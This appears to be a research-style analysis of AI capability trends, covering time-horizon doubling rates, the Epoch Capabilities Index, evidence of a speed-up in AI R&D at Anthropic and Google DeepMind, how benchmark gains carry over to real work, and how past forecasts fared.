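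Mertens and colleagues estimated that the task length models could handle at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, based on the best models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. This is faster than most of METR's estimates for software. But over the same 15 months, success on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose only from about 60% to 70%. At that rate, the odds of an acceptable answer would double in about two years. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length.

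The doubling time is short mainly because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer. In Mertens and colleagues' fit to METR's data, success falls four times as steeply with task length as in the fit to their own data. With that steeper slope, the same rise in the odds of success would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They recognised this problem and preferred to measure progress by the change in success rates.

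The contradiction is more obvious under stricter standards. When answers had to be better than an average worker's rather than merely acceptable, task length doubled faster, every 1.6 months, but the failure rate halved more slowly, every 3.2 to 4.5 years. A company that needs excellent answers would learn little from the 1.6-month figure about how soon it could rely on a model.

Disagreement among the people judging the answers may partly explain the slow rise in success, since it can keep scores below 100%, just as wrong labels do. The size of this effect is unknown because only one worker judged each set of five answers.

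### Comparing domains by the odds of success

Odds allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the slope of each domain's curve. METR's data can be roughly converted to odds. The models it tested have 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so shortening a task about fivefold raises the odds of success from 1 to 4. Two doublings of the odds correspond to about 2.3 doublings of task length. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the odds double about every five months.

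By this measure, software agents improved more than four times as fast as models doing text-based office work, but office work appears to have improved faster when measured by task length. The comparison is still only approximate because the odds come from different tests with different standards of success. The table includes the earlier estimates for picture questions and for votes on chatbots' writing.

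| Domain | Measure | Period | Doubling time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Task length at 50% success | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.3 months | Fairly good for the trend, weaker for any one model |
| Software | Odds of success | 2023 to late 2025 | about 5 months | Moderate; converted from task length |
| Computer use from screenshots | Task length at 50% success | May 2025 to June 2026 | about 4 months | Low; few scores and an assumed slope |
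| Computer use from screenshots | Odds of success | May 2025 to June 2026 | about 5 months | Low; two scores on different versions of a test |
| Expert questions about pictures (MMMU) | Odds of a correct answer | 2023 to early 2026 | about 11 months | Moderate; also measures knowledge |
| Video understanding | Task length at 50% success | to 2025 | no meaningful figure | Human time barely predicts success |
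| Text-based office work | Task length at a fixed success rate | mid-2024 to late 2025 | 2.7 months | Low as a measure of ability; success hardly depends on length |
| Text-based office work | Odds of an acceptable answer | mid-2024 to late 2025 | about 2 years | Moderate; many ratings, but only short, self-contained tasks |
| Chatbot answers (LMArena) | Odds of winning a vote | early 2023 to early 2025 | about 13 months | Moderate; voters also reward length and formatting |

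## Has progress sped up since 2024?

Since about April 2024, combined benchmark scores have risen nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. METR estimates that Anthropic's models began improving even faster in October 2025, but Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential. Google DeepMind reported a steady pace for its own models.

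### How the index joins different benchmarks

Most of this evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so the average model had scores on only about seven of them.

Each model gets an ability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

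expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is the logistic curve applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single question.

Suppose three benchmarks all have a slope of 0.1. An older model scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the medium one. By the formula, the easy benchmark is about 14 points below the model's ability and the medium one about 14 points above it, so they are about 28 points apart. A newer model scores 80% on the medium benchmark and 20% on the hard one, so those two are also about 28 points apart. The hard benchmark is therefore about 55 points harder than the easy one, although neither model was tested on both.

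Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated every ability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch AI now uses a version that also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so the calculation doesn't force scores to rise steadily over time.

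The slope determines how much a given gain in ability changes the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. In WeirdML, models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract pattern puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
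| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

These slopes explain why the index has no doubling time, even when it rises steadily. A gain of 8.7 points doubles the odds of success on WeirdML, while 3.3 points are enough on ARC-AGI. If a model gained 15 points a year, its odds would double about every seven months on WeirdML and in under three months on ARC-AGI.

Like other indices, this one has no natural zero, so percentage gains on it are meaningless. GPT-5 scores 66% more than GPT-4 on the scale in Ho and colleagues' paper, but only 19% more on Epoch AI's published index, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But if the trend line becomes twice as steep on one scale, it also becomes twice as steep on the other, so both show the same change of pace.

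### Little of it tests vision or prose

Most of the 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper test mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge or common sense. Three mainly test understanding of images or video: GeoBench (identifying where a photograph was taken), VideoMME (answering questions about videos) and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (physical reasoning about pictures). Two others, OSWorld and OSUniverse, test how well models operate a desktop computer. Only one, a story-writing benchmark by Lech Mazur, grades prose.

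Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The index has since grown to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but it still needs scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI therefore leaves out ratings from head-to-head comparisons, including LMArena's, the longest record of which chatbot answers people prefer.

Models with almost the same ECI can differ widely in vision. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and GPT-5.4 has 156, yet GPT-5.4 read more than five times as many ClockBench clocks correctly. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2025, when several Claude models did better on software repairs and worse on GeoBench than their ability predicted. They cite an analysis by their Epoch AI colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is roughly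 general ability, and the second, which he called "Claudiness", is a combination of strong programming with weaker vision and mathematics.

### The change of pace in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a speed-up by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, and ability rises by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the factor of two they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

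They had also tested the method on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the data's noise and time span. They recommended using it to spot possible accelerations that need other evidence.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. The index rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). When Epoch AI redrew the records at random 2,000 times, two trend lines fit them better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, even after a penalty for the added complexity.

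The earlier rate is less certain. Epoch AI advised caution with scores from before 2023 because few of those models were tested on enough benchmarks for a precise estimate. Megatron-Turing NLG, which had the highest score when Microsoft and Nvidia released it in January 2022, has an interval from 94 to 127, equal to four years of progress at 8.3 points a year. Epoch AI says that leaving out the early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

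The date of the change is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, just after that interval ends. They could still be the cause, because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the lines couldn't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting lines would have to meet before then.

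### Three measures out of four

A smooth curve might describe the records better than two lines, but Epoch AI didn't test one until April 2026. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the process.

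The four measures tested this way were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index of WeirdML results. On the first three, a single straight line predicted poorly, and the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

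Several curves that speed up continuously predicted almost as well as the top-ranked curve, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. It judged how secure each ranking was by leaving out small parts of the data and checking whether a different curve ranked first. It called this method approximate, not a formal statistical test.

WeirdML showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that companies hadn't trained their models for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

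The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without checkable answers. It had no suitable long-running benchmark to test this, and said it would like to add benchmarks from other fields.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI compared the two kinds of model again using data from September 2026. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI left out models released before 2023, whose scores are the least reliable.

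The lower figure depends heavily on GPT-4. Its score was about three points above the fitted line for its release date, and no other model in the data beat it for almost a year. Without GPT-4, the same calculation on the other nine non-reasoning models gives 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models would then have improved about 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning models, instead of more than twice as fast.

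That smaller ratio covers only 12 months of non-reasoning models, so it isn't a better estimate. But it suggests that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, and that reasoning models may not account for the whole change of pace. Reasoning models also brought a one-off gain, as their line started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models in September 2024. That is a little over nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

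### Has the pace risen again at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, a period that began around the time of the earlier speed-up. If that is right, progress at Anthropic has sped up a second time.

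According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

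| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then and make 1.4 the safer figure. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's data more.

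#### A faster trend or a single jump

A single large improvement can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds 10 more. The index rises 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, then goes back to rising 15 points a year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, because their scores continue the steeper line. He accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support that view. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

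In Epoch AI's public scores, a single release changes how much Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it rose by 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, the later rate is 16.4 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate.

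Public models from all companies have stayed close to Epoch AI's trend line of 14 points a year. That trend predicts a record score of about 167 for late October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 that month, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first place. So the case that the pace has recently doubled depends mostly on models that outsiders can't test.

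#### What Anthropic withheld

It also depends on evidence that outsiders can't read. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that it had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

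Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In its August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

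The redactions matter more for METR's conclusion than for the benchmark trend, which METR published. That trend supports anything from almost no change to nearly a threefold speed-up. Only METR and Anthropic can judge whether the redacted evidence justifies concluding that the speed-up was twofold.

### Google DeepMind's steady rate

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in its organisation.

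Google's best score from Epoch AI has also risen faster recently. It rose by about 10 points in the 11 months between Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), then by about 11 more in roughly eight months with Gemini 4 Argon. One strong model isn't enough to establish a new trend, so this doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's account.

The company's public position may be changing. One of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer in November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

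The two companies' findings can both be correct, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind use different indices and may use AI in their research to different degrees. But Google DeepMind measured its own progress, while METR, an outside organisation, had access to Anthropic's internal data. The public cannot check either index.

### What could have caused the speed-up?

#### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

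Reasoning models are the most likely main cause of the 2024 speed-up. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. This works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, where the speed-ups are clearest.

The effect of reinforcement learning is hard to separate from that of other changes that came at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that models also began to use much more computation while answering. Some of the gain in scores therefore comes from this extra computation, and the record-holding models became several times more expensive to run each year.

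#### More training compute

Faster growth in training compute can't explain much of the 2024 change. Ho and colleagues estimated how ability rises with compute by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family:

C = k ln(F) + b

F is training compute and b is the quality of the methods. The average value of k was 0.168, so doubling the compute adds 0.12 units of ability. Raising the pace from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year would take almost three extra doublings of compute every year. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would have had to start growing about 37-fold a year. Epoch AI found that training compute for the largest language models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020.

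k is uncertain, with estimates from the three Llama generations ranging from 0.12 to 0.20. Even the highest estimate would require compute to grow about 27-fold a year. However, the calculation covers only training, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic. A larger training run can still raise a particular model above the trend, and Google DeepMind says this happened with Gemini 4 Argon.

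#### AI's help with research

Help from AI is unlikely to have caused the 2024 speed-up. METR estimates that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of less than ten minutes on software tasks. Help from AI is a more plausible cause of any change in pace since late 2025.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic. If progress there is twice as fast as in the earlier period, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Google DeepMind's report suggests that having AI write most of the code isn't enough by itself to speed up progress.

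#### Benchmarks where companies train hardest

The choice of benchmarks may make the speed-up look more general than it is. Companies train hardest on skills such as programming and mathematics, partly because they can check the results automatically. Benchmark designers favour the same skills for the same reason. An index with many such benchmarks will rise faster when training on those skills improves, even if other skills don't improve.

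Ho and colleagues' method makes this worse in one way, because it counts each benchmark separately. Splitting a mathematics test into two similar halves would double the weight of mathematics, even though the questions were the same. The index has only one writing benchmark and few visual ones, so writing and vision have little influence on it.

The gains in mathematics and programming are real, and some may carry over to other skills. For example, a model that reasons better may also plan a story or interpret a diagram better. But this evidence can't show whether that happened, because the ECI's pace could have doubled in 2024 even if models' writing and image understanding kept improving at the same rate as before.

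## Do doublings on tests carry over to real work?

Gains on tests carry over only partly to real work. On research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to AI agents in 2026, the odds of success doubled every four to five months, about as fast as on software tests. But the tasks that agents could finish reliably were much shorter than test results suggest. Scores can overstate useful gains because test questions leak into training data, programs can grade only some kinds of work, and a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs.

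### Questions that models have seen before

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and one way to detect it is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on questions written after it finished training.

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *MathArena* using the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. They tested models on the 2024 and 2025 exams and allowed for differences in difficulty by comparing each model with the people who took the same exam. Most models did better on the 2024 questions than their 2025 results would predict, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points.

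Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam found signs of the same problem in software in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025). They showed models only the text of a bug report and asked which file needed fixing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% of the time on problems from projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may reflect general familiarity with famous projects, which isn't cheating and can be useful.

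Leaked test questions distort a doubling time only if they help newer models more than older ones. That is likely when a test has been public for years, because its questions have had more time to get into newer models' training data. Suppose one model scores 50% on an exam and another, released 20 months later, scores 80%. The odds of a correct answer have doubled every 10 months. If the newer model would have scored only 70% on fresh questions, and the older one still 50%, the true doubling time is about 16 months.

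Contamination doesn't account for all the progress. ImageNet classifiers kept nearly the same ranking when tested on new photographs, and METR keeps most of its software tasks private.

### Work that a program can't score

Most of the tests with the shortest doubling times use a program to check the answers. In 2025, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects and passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of its solutions was ready for the projects to adopt. Common faults included missing documentation and too few tests of the new code.

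METR estimated that a person could typically make a passing solution usable in under half an hour, but a test that records the solution as a full success doesn't count that time.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. But a program scored even the messiest tasks, so this is weak evidence about work that requires judgement.

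METR's November 2026 update included some of that work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the METR researchers who scored the designs didn't consider any of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

However, the models had improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently pass this bar without being good enough to use. These ratings have no true zero, so the improvement has no doubling time. METR also has only a few judgement tasks, as Faisal notes, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

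An earlier evaluation shows the same contrast in a single model. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model in June. It solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it showed poor judgment about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

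### Half right is often not good enough

A 50% success rate can be useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer can ask an agent for a fix, run the tests and throw the fix away if it doesn't work. If checking the work takes almost as long as doing it, an agent that fails half the time saves little time.

The logistic curve shows how much requiring a higher success rate shortens the time horizon. The table uses the same invented model as the explanation of METR's method. That model has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes.

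| Required success rate | Time horizon | Doublings needed to reach 128 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 128 minutes | 0 |
| 80% | 26 minutes | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 3.7 |
| 99% | 38 seconds | 7.7 |

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months at every success rate, the 99% horizon would take about 28 months to reach 128 minutes. Requiring a higher success rate would therefore delay useful performance, even though the doubling time stays the same.

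The 99% row is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. OpenAI's internal data suggest that this may not hold for real work.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks given to them by the company's researchers. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents finished 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, without anyone stepping in. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

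The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, but task length didn't. The tasks were two to four hours long in both months.

The odds of success are easier to compare with other results. They rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks, doubling every 4.6 months, and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, doubling every 3.8 months. METR's software results convert to a doubling of the odds about every five months.

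The two groups of tasks also give a rough estimate of how the length of task agents could finish changed. In October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%), so the length of task they could finish 23% of the time had more than doubled. Fitting a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each group placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, gives lengths for other success rates.

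| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of task that agents complete 50% of the time grew at a pace similar to METR's estimates. The length they complete 80% of the time hardly grew, because the agents improved most on the longer tasks and their success rate now declines more gradually with task length. The 80% figures are much less certain, since they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours.

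The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so both rows may be misleading. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the models stayed the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs and a 75% failure rate for complex code used to run models. If a team gave its agents only these two kinds of work and raised the share of checks from a quarter to a half, overall success would rise from about 39% to 52%. Researchers who trust agents more may instead give them harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement.

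### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

The writer and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that test trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that he extrapolated from models' scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. He uses an 80% success rate throughout.

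Faisal reports that Naam puts the real horizon at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. The ECI scores of the companies' models imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours, respectively. Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times that for Google.

He thinks the main reason is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

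One of three objections Naam records to his comparison is that the ECI might be the wrong measure. Most of its benchmarks have no human completion times, so converting it into hours adds error. But METR's latest results give a similar answer without the ECI. The best recent models complete tasks that take people about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, as it was for earlier models, the 80% horizon is between seven and ten hours. That is 25 to 38 times Naam's 16 minutes, so his ratio of 33 is plausible. His 26.7-hour estimate and the ratios of 133 and 177 that depend on it look too high.

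Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That couldn't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with that company's own work, but it would limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. That is a looser standard than OpenAI's, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR has seen more of Anthropic's data, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence, and Naam calls for Anthropic to publish more.

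The third objection, that some tasks may be impossible, matters most for the 80% horizon. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get a result that the data can't support. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible for anyone. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. This cuts the invented model's 80% horizon from 26 minutes to five, while its 50% horizon falls only from 128 minutes to 85. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

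OpenAI's figures are therefore safer to compare at 50% success. My rough curve puts the October horizon at a little over two hours, about one-eighteenth of METR's working week, though full data would give a more reliable estimate.

Much of the remaining gap may arise because the two sets of hours measure different people. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's hours appear to refer to its own researchers, who already know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software. If that applied here, a nine-hour METR task would take an insider between half an hour and two hours, and Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold. That range comes from a handful of problems, so the correction is only rough. METR's human times are also uncertain for other reasons, and the factor of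 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated would alone put Naam's gap anywhere from 14-fold to 76-fold.

Naam is right that a horizon from METR's chart greatly overstates how much of an experienced employee's work an agent can do unaided. But his ratios don't show that agents are 33 times less capable than tests suggest, because the two sets of hours come from different people doing different tasks.

He also argues that the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. The size of the increase depends heavily on the 80% standard. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold in seven months. Between March and October, OpenAI's task length grew about 1.3-fold at 80% success and 2.6-fold at 50%, so the gap would have widened threefold at 80% but only 1.5-fold at 50%.

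### What people gain from AI's help

Most people still use AI as a helper, so another measure of its usefulness is how much better or faster they work with it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model.

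Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, and the time horizon would have grown 2.2-fold between the releases if it doubled every 3.6 months. The two gains are similar in size, but test gains should carry over best to tasks like this one, where a program can measure running time exactly.

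When AI speeds up only part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less. If AI makes two-thirds of a researcher's work ten times faster, the whole job becomes only 2.5 times faster, because the remaining third takes as long as before. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes the same point about AI research, where hard-to-automate tasks could take up a growing share of researchers' time and hold back progress.

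#### Breast-cancer screening

Some of the best evidence on the practical value of computer vision comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI system marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram's cancer risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

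Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The percentage detected therefore rose mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening, rather than because fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm.

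The gain looks small compared with the multiples that companies and journalists quote for benchmarks. The share of cancers detected rose by 9%, and the share missed fell by about a quarter. The odds of detection rose 1.5-fold, from 2.8 to 4.1, while the odds of a correct answer on MMMU, the exam with pictures, rose almost sixfold in 29 months.

However, the MMMU figure compares an old model with a new one, while the trial compared radiologists with and without the same AI system, so the trial gives no doubling time. It also measured AI against a demanding standard, two trained specialists. The women were screened in 2021 and 2022, so the results describe a system several years older than today's.

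A gain of 6.7 percentage points means that screening finds 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Interim results had also shown that radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which could matter as much as the extra detections to a clinic short of specialists.

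## How well have extrapolated trends predicted later systems?

Forecasts of benchmark scores about a year ahead have often been close, and the largest errors have mostly been underestimates, especially in mathematics. The few forecasts about computer vision were more accurate. But past data can't show when a trend will end, and forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks have a shorter and more mixed record.

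### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MMLU and MATH tested language models, the latter on competition mathematics problems. The other two benchmarks tested vision. Something Something v2 uses short clips of people handling objects, and the contest's version of CIFAR-10 uses small photographs altered to mislead the classifier.

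The table shows the first year's results.

| Benchmark | Field | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Language | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | Language | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | Vision | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| CIFAR-10, altered photographs | Vision | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

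Both language scores were above the contestants' 90% intervals. One vision score was higher than they predicted and the other was lower, but both were within the intervals.

A single system caused the large miss on MATH. The forecast was 12.7%, but Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high.

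The prizes were small, so the contestants may not have tried very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that a model would score above 50% on MATH by 2026, and a model did so four years before then.

By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6%, well above the 52% that contestants had predicted for 2025. New forecasts made in mid-2022, after Minerva's score came out, were generally more accurate. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the 2023 results were near the middle of his own new forecasts for both MATH and MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time but again badly underestimated MMLU.

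In a separate tournament, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) at first gave only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They hadn't taken Minerva into account. AI experts in the same tournament predicted higher scores.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she forecast a higher figure because growth might have sped up.

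Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This was half of Cotra's forecast, but she called the forecast much too conservative because ten months remained. In that time, the horizon would reach 32 hours at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, or 82 hours at one doubling every 3.6 months.

The estimate alone couldn't show that she was wrong, because the same two rates starting from 5.3 hours give 14 and 36 hours, one below her forecast and one above it. She also relied on the task results, which showed that Opus 4.6 could, at least some of the time, solve 14 of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours.

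Cotra's revised guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If the working week reported from METR's November update means roughly 40 hours, her January forecast was too low, but her revised guess may prove too high.

Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks better so far. She predicted a record of 169 by December, in line with the index's recent growth of 15.5 points a year. By October, three models had scored 166 or more.

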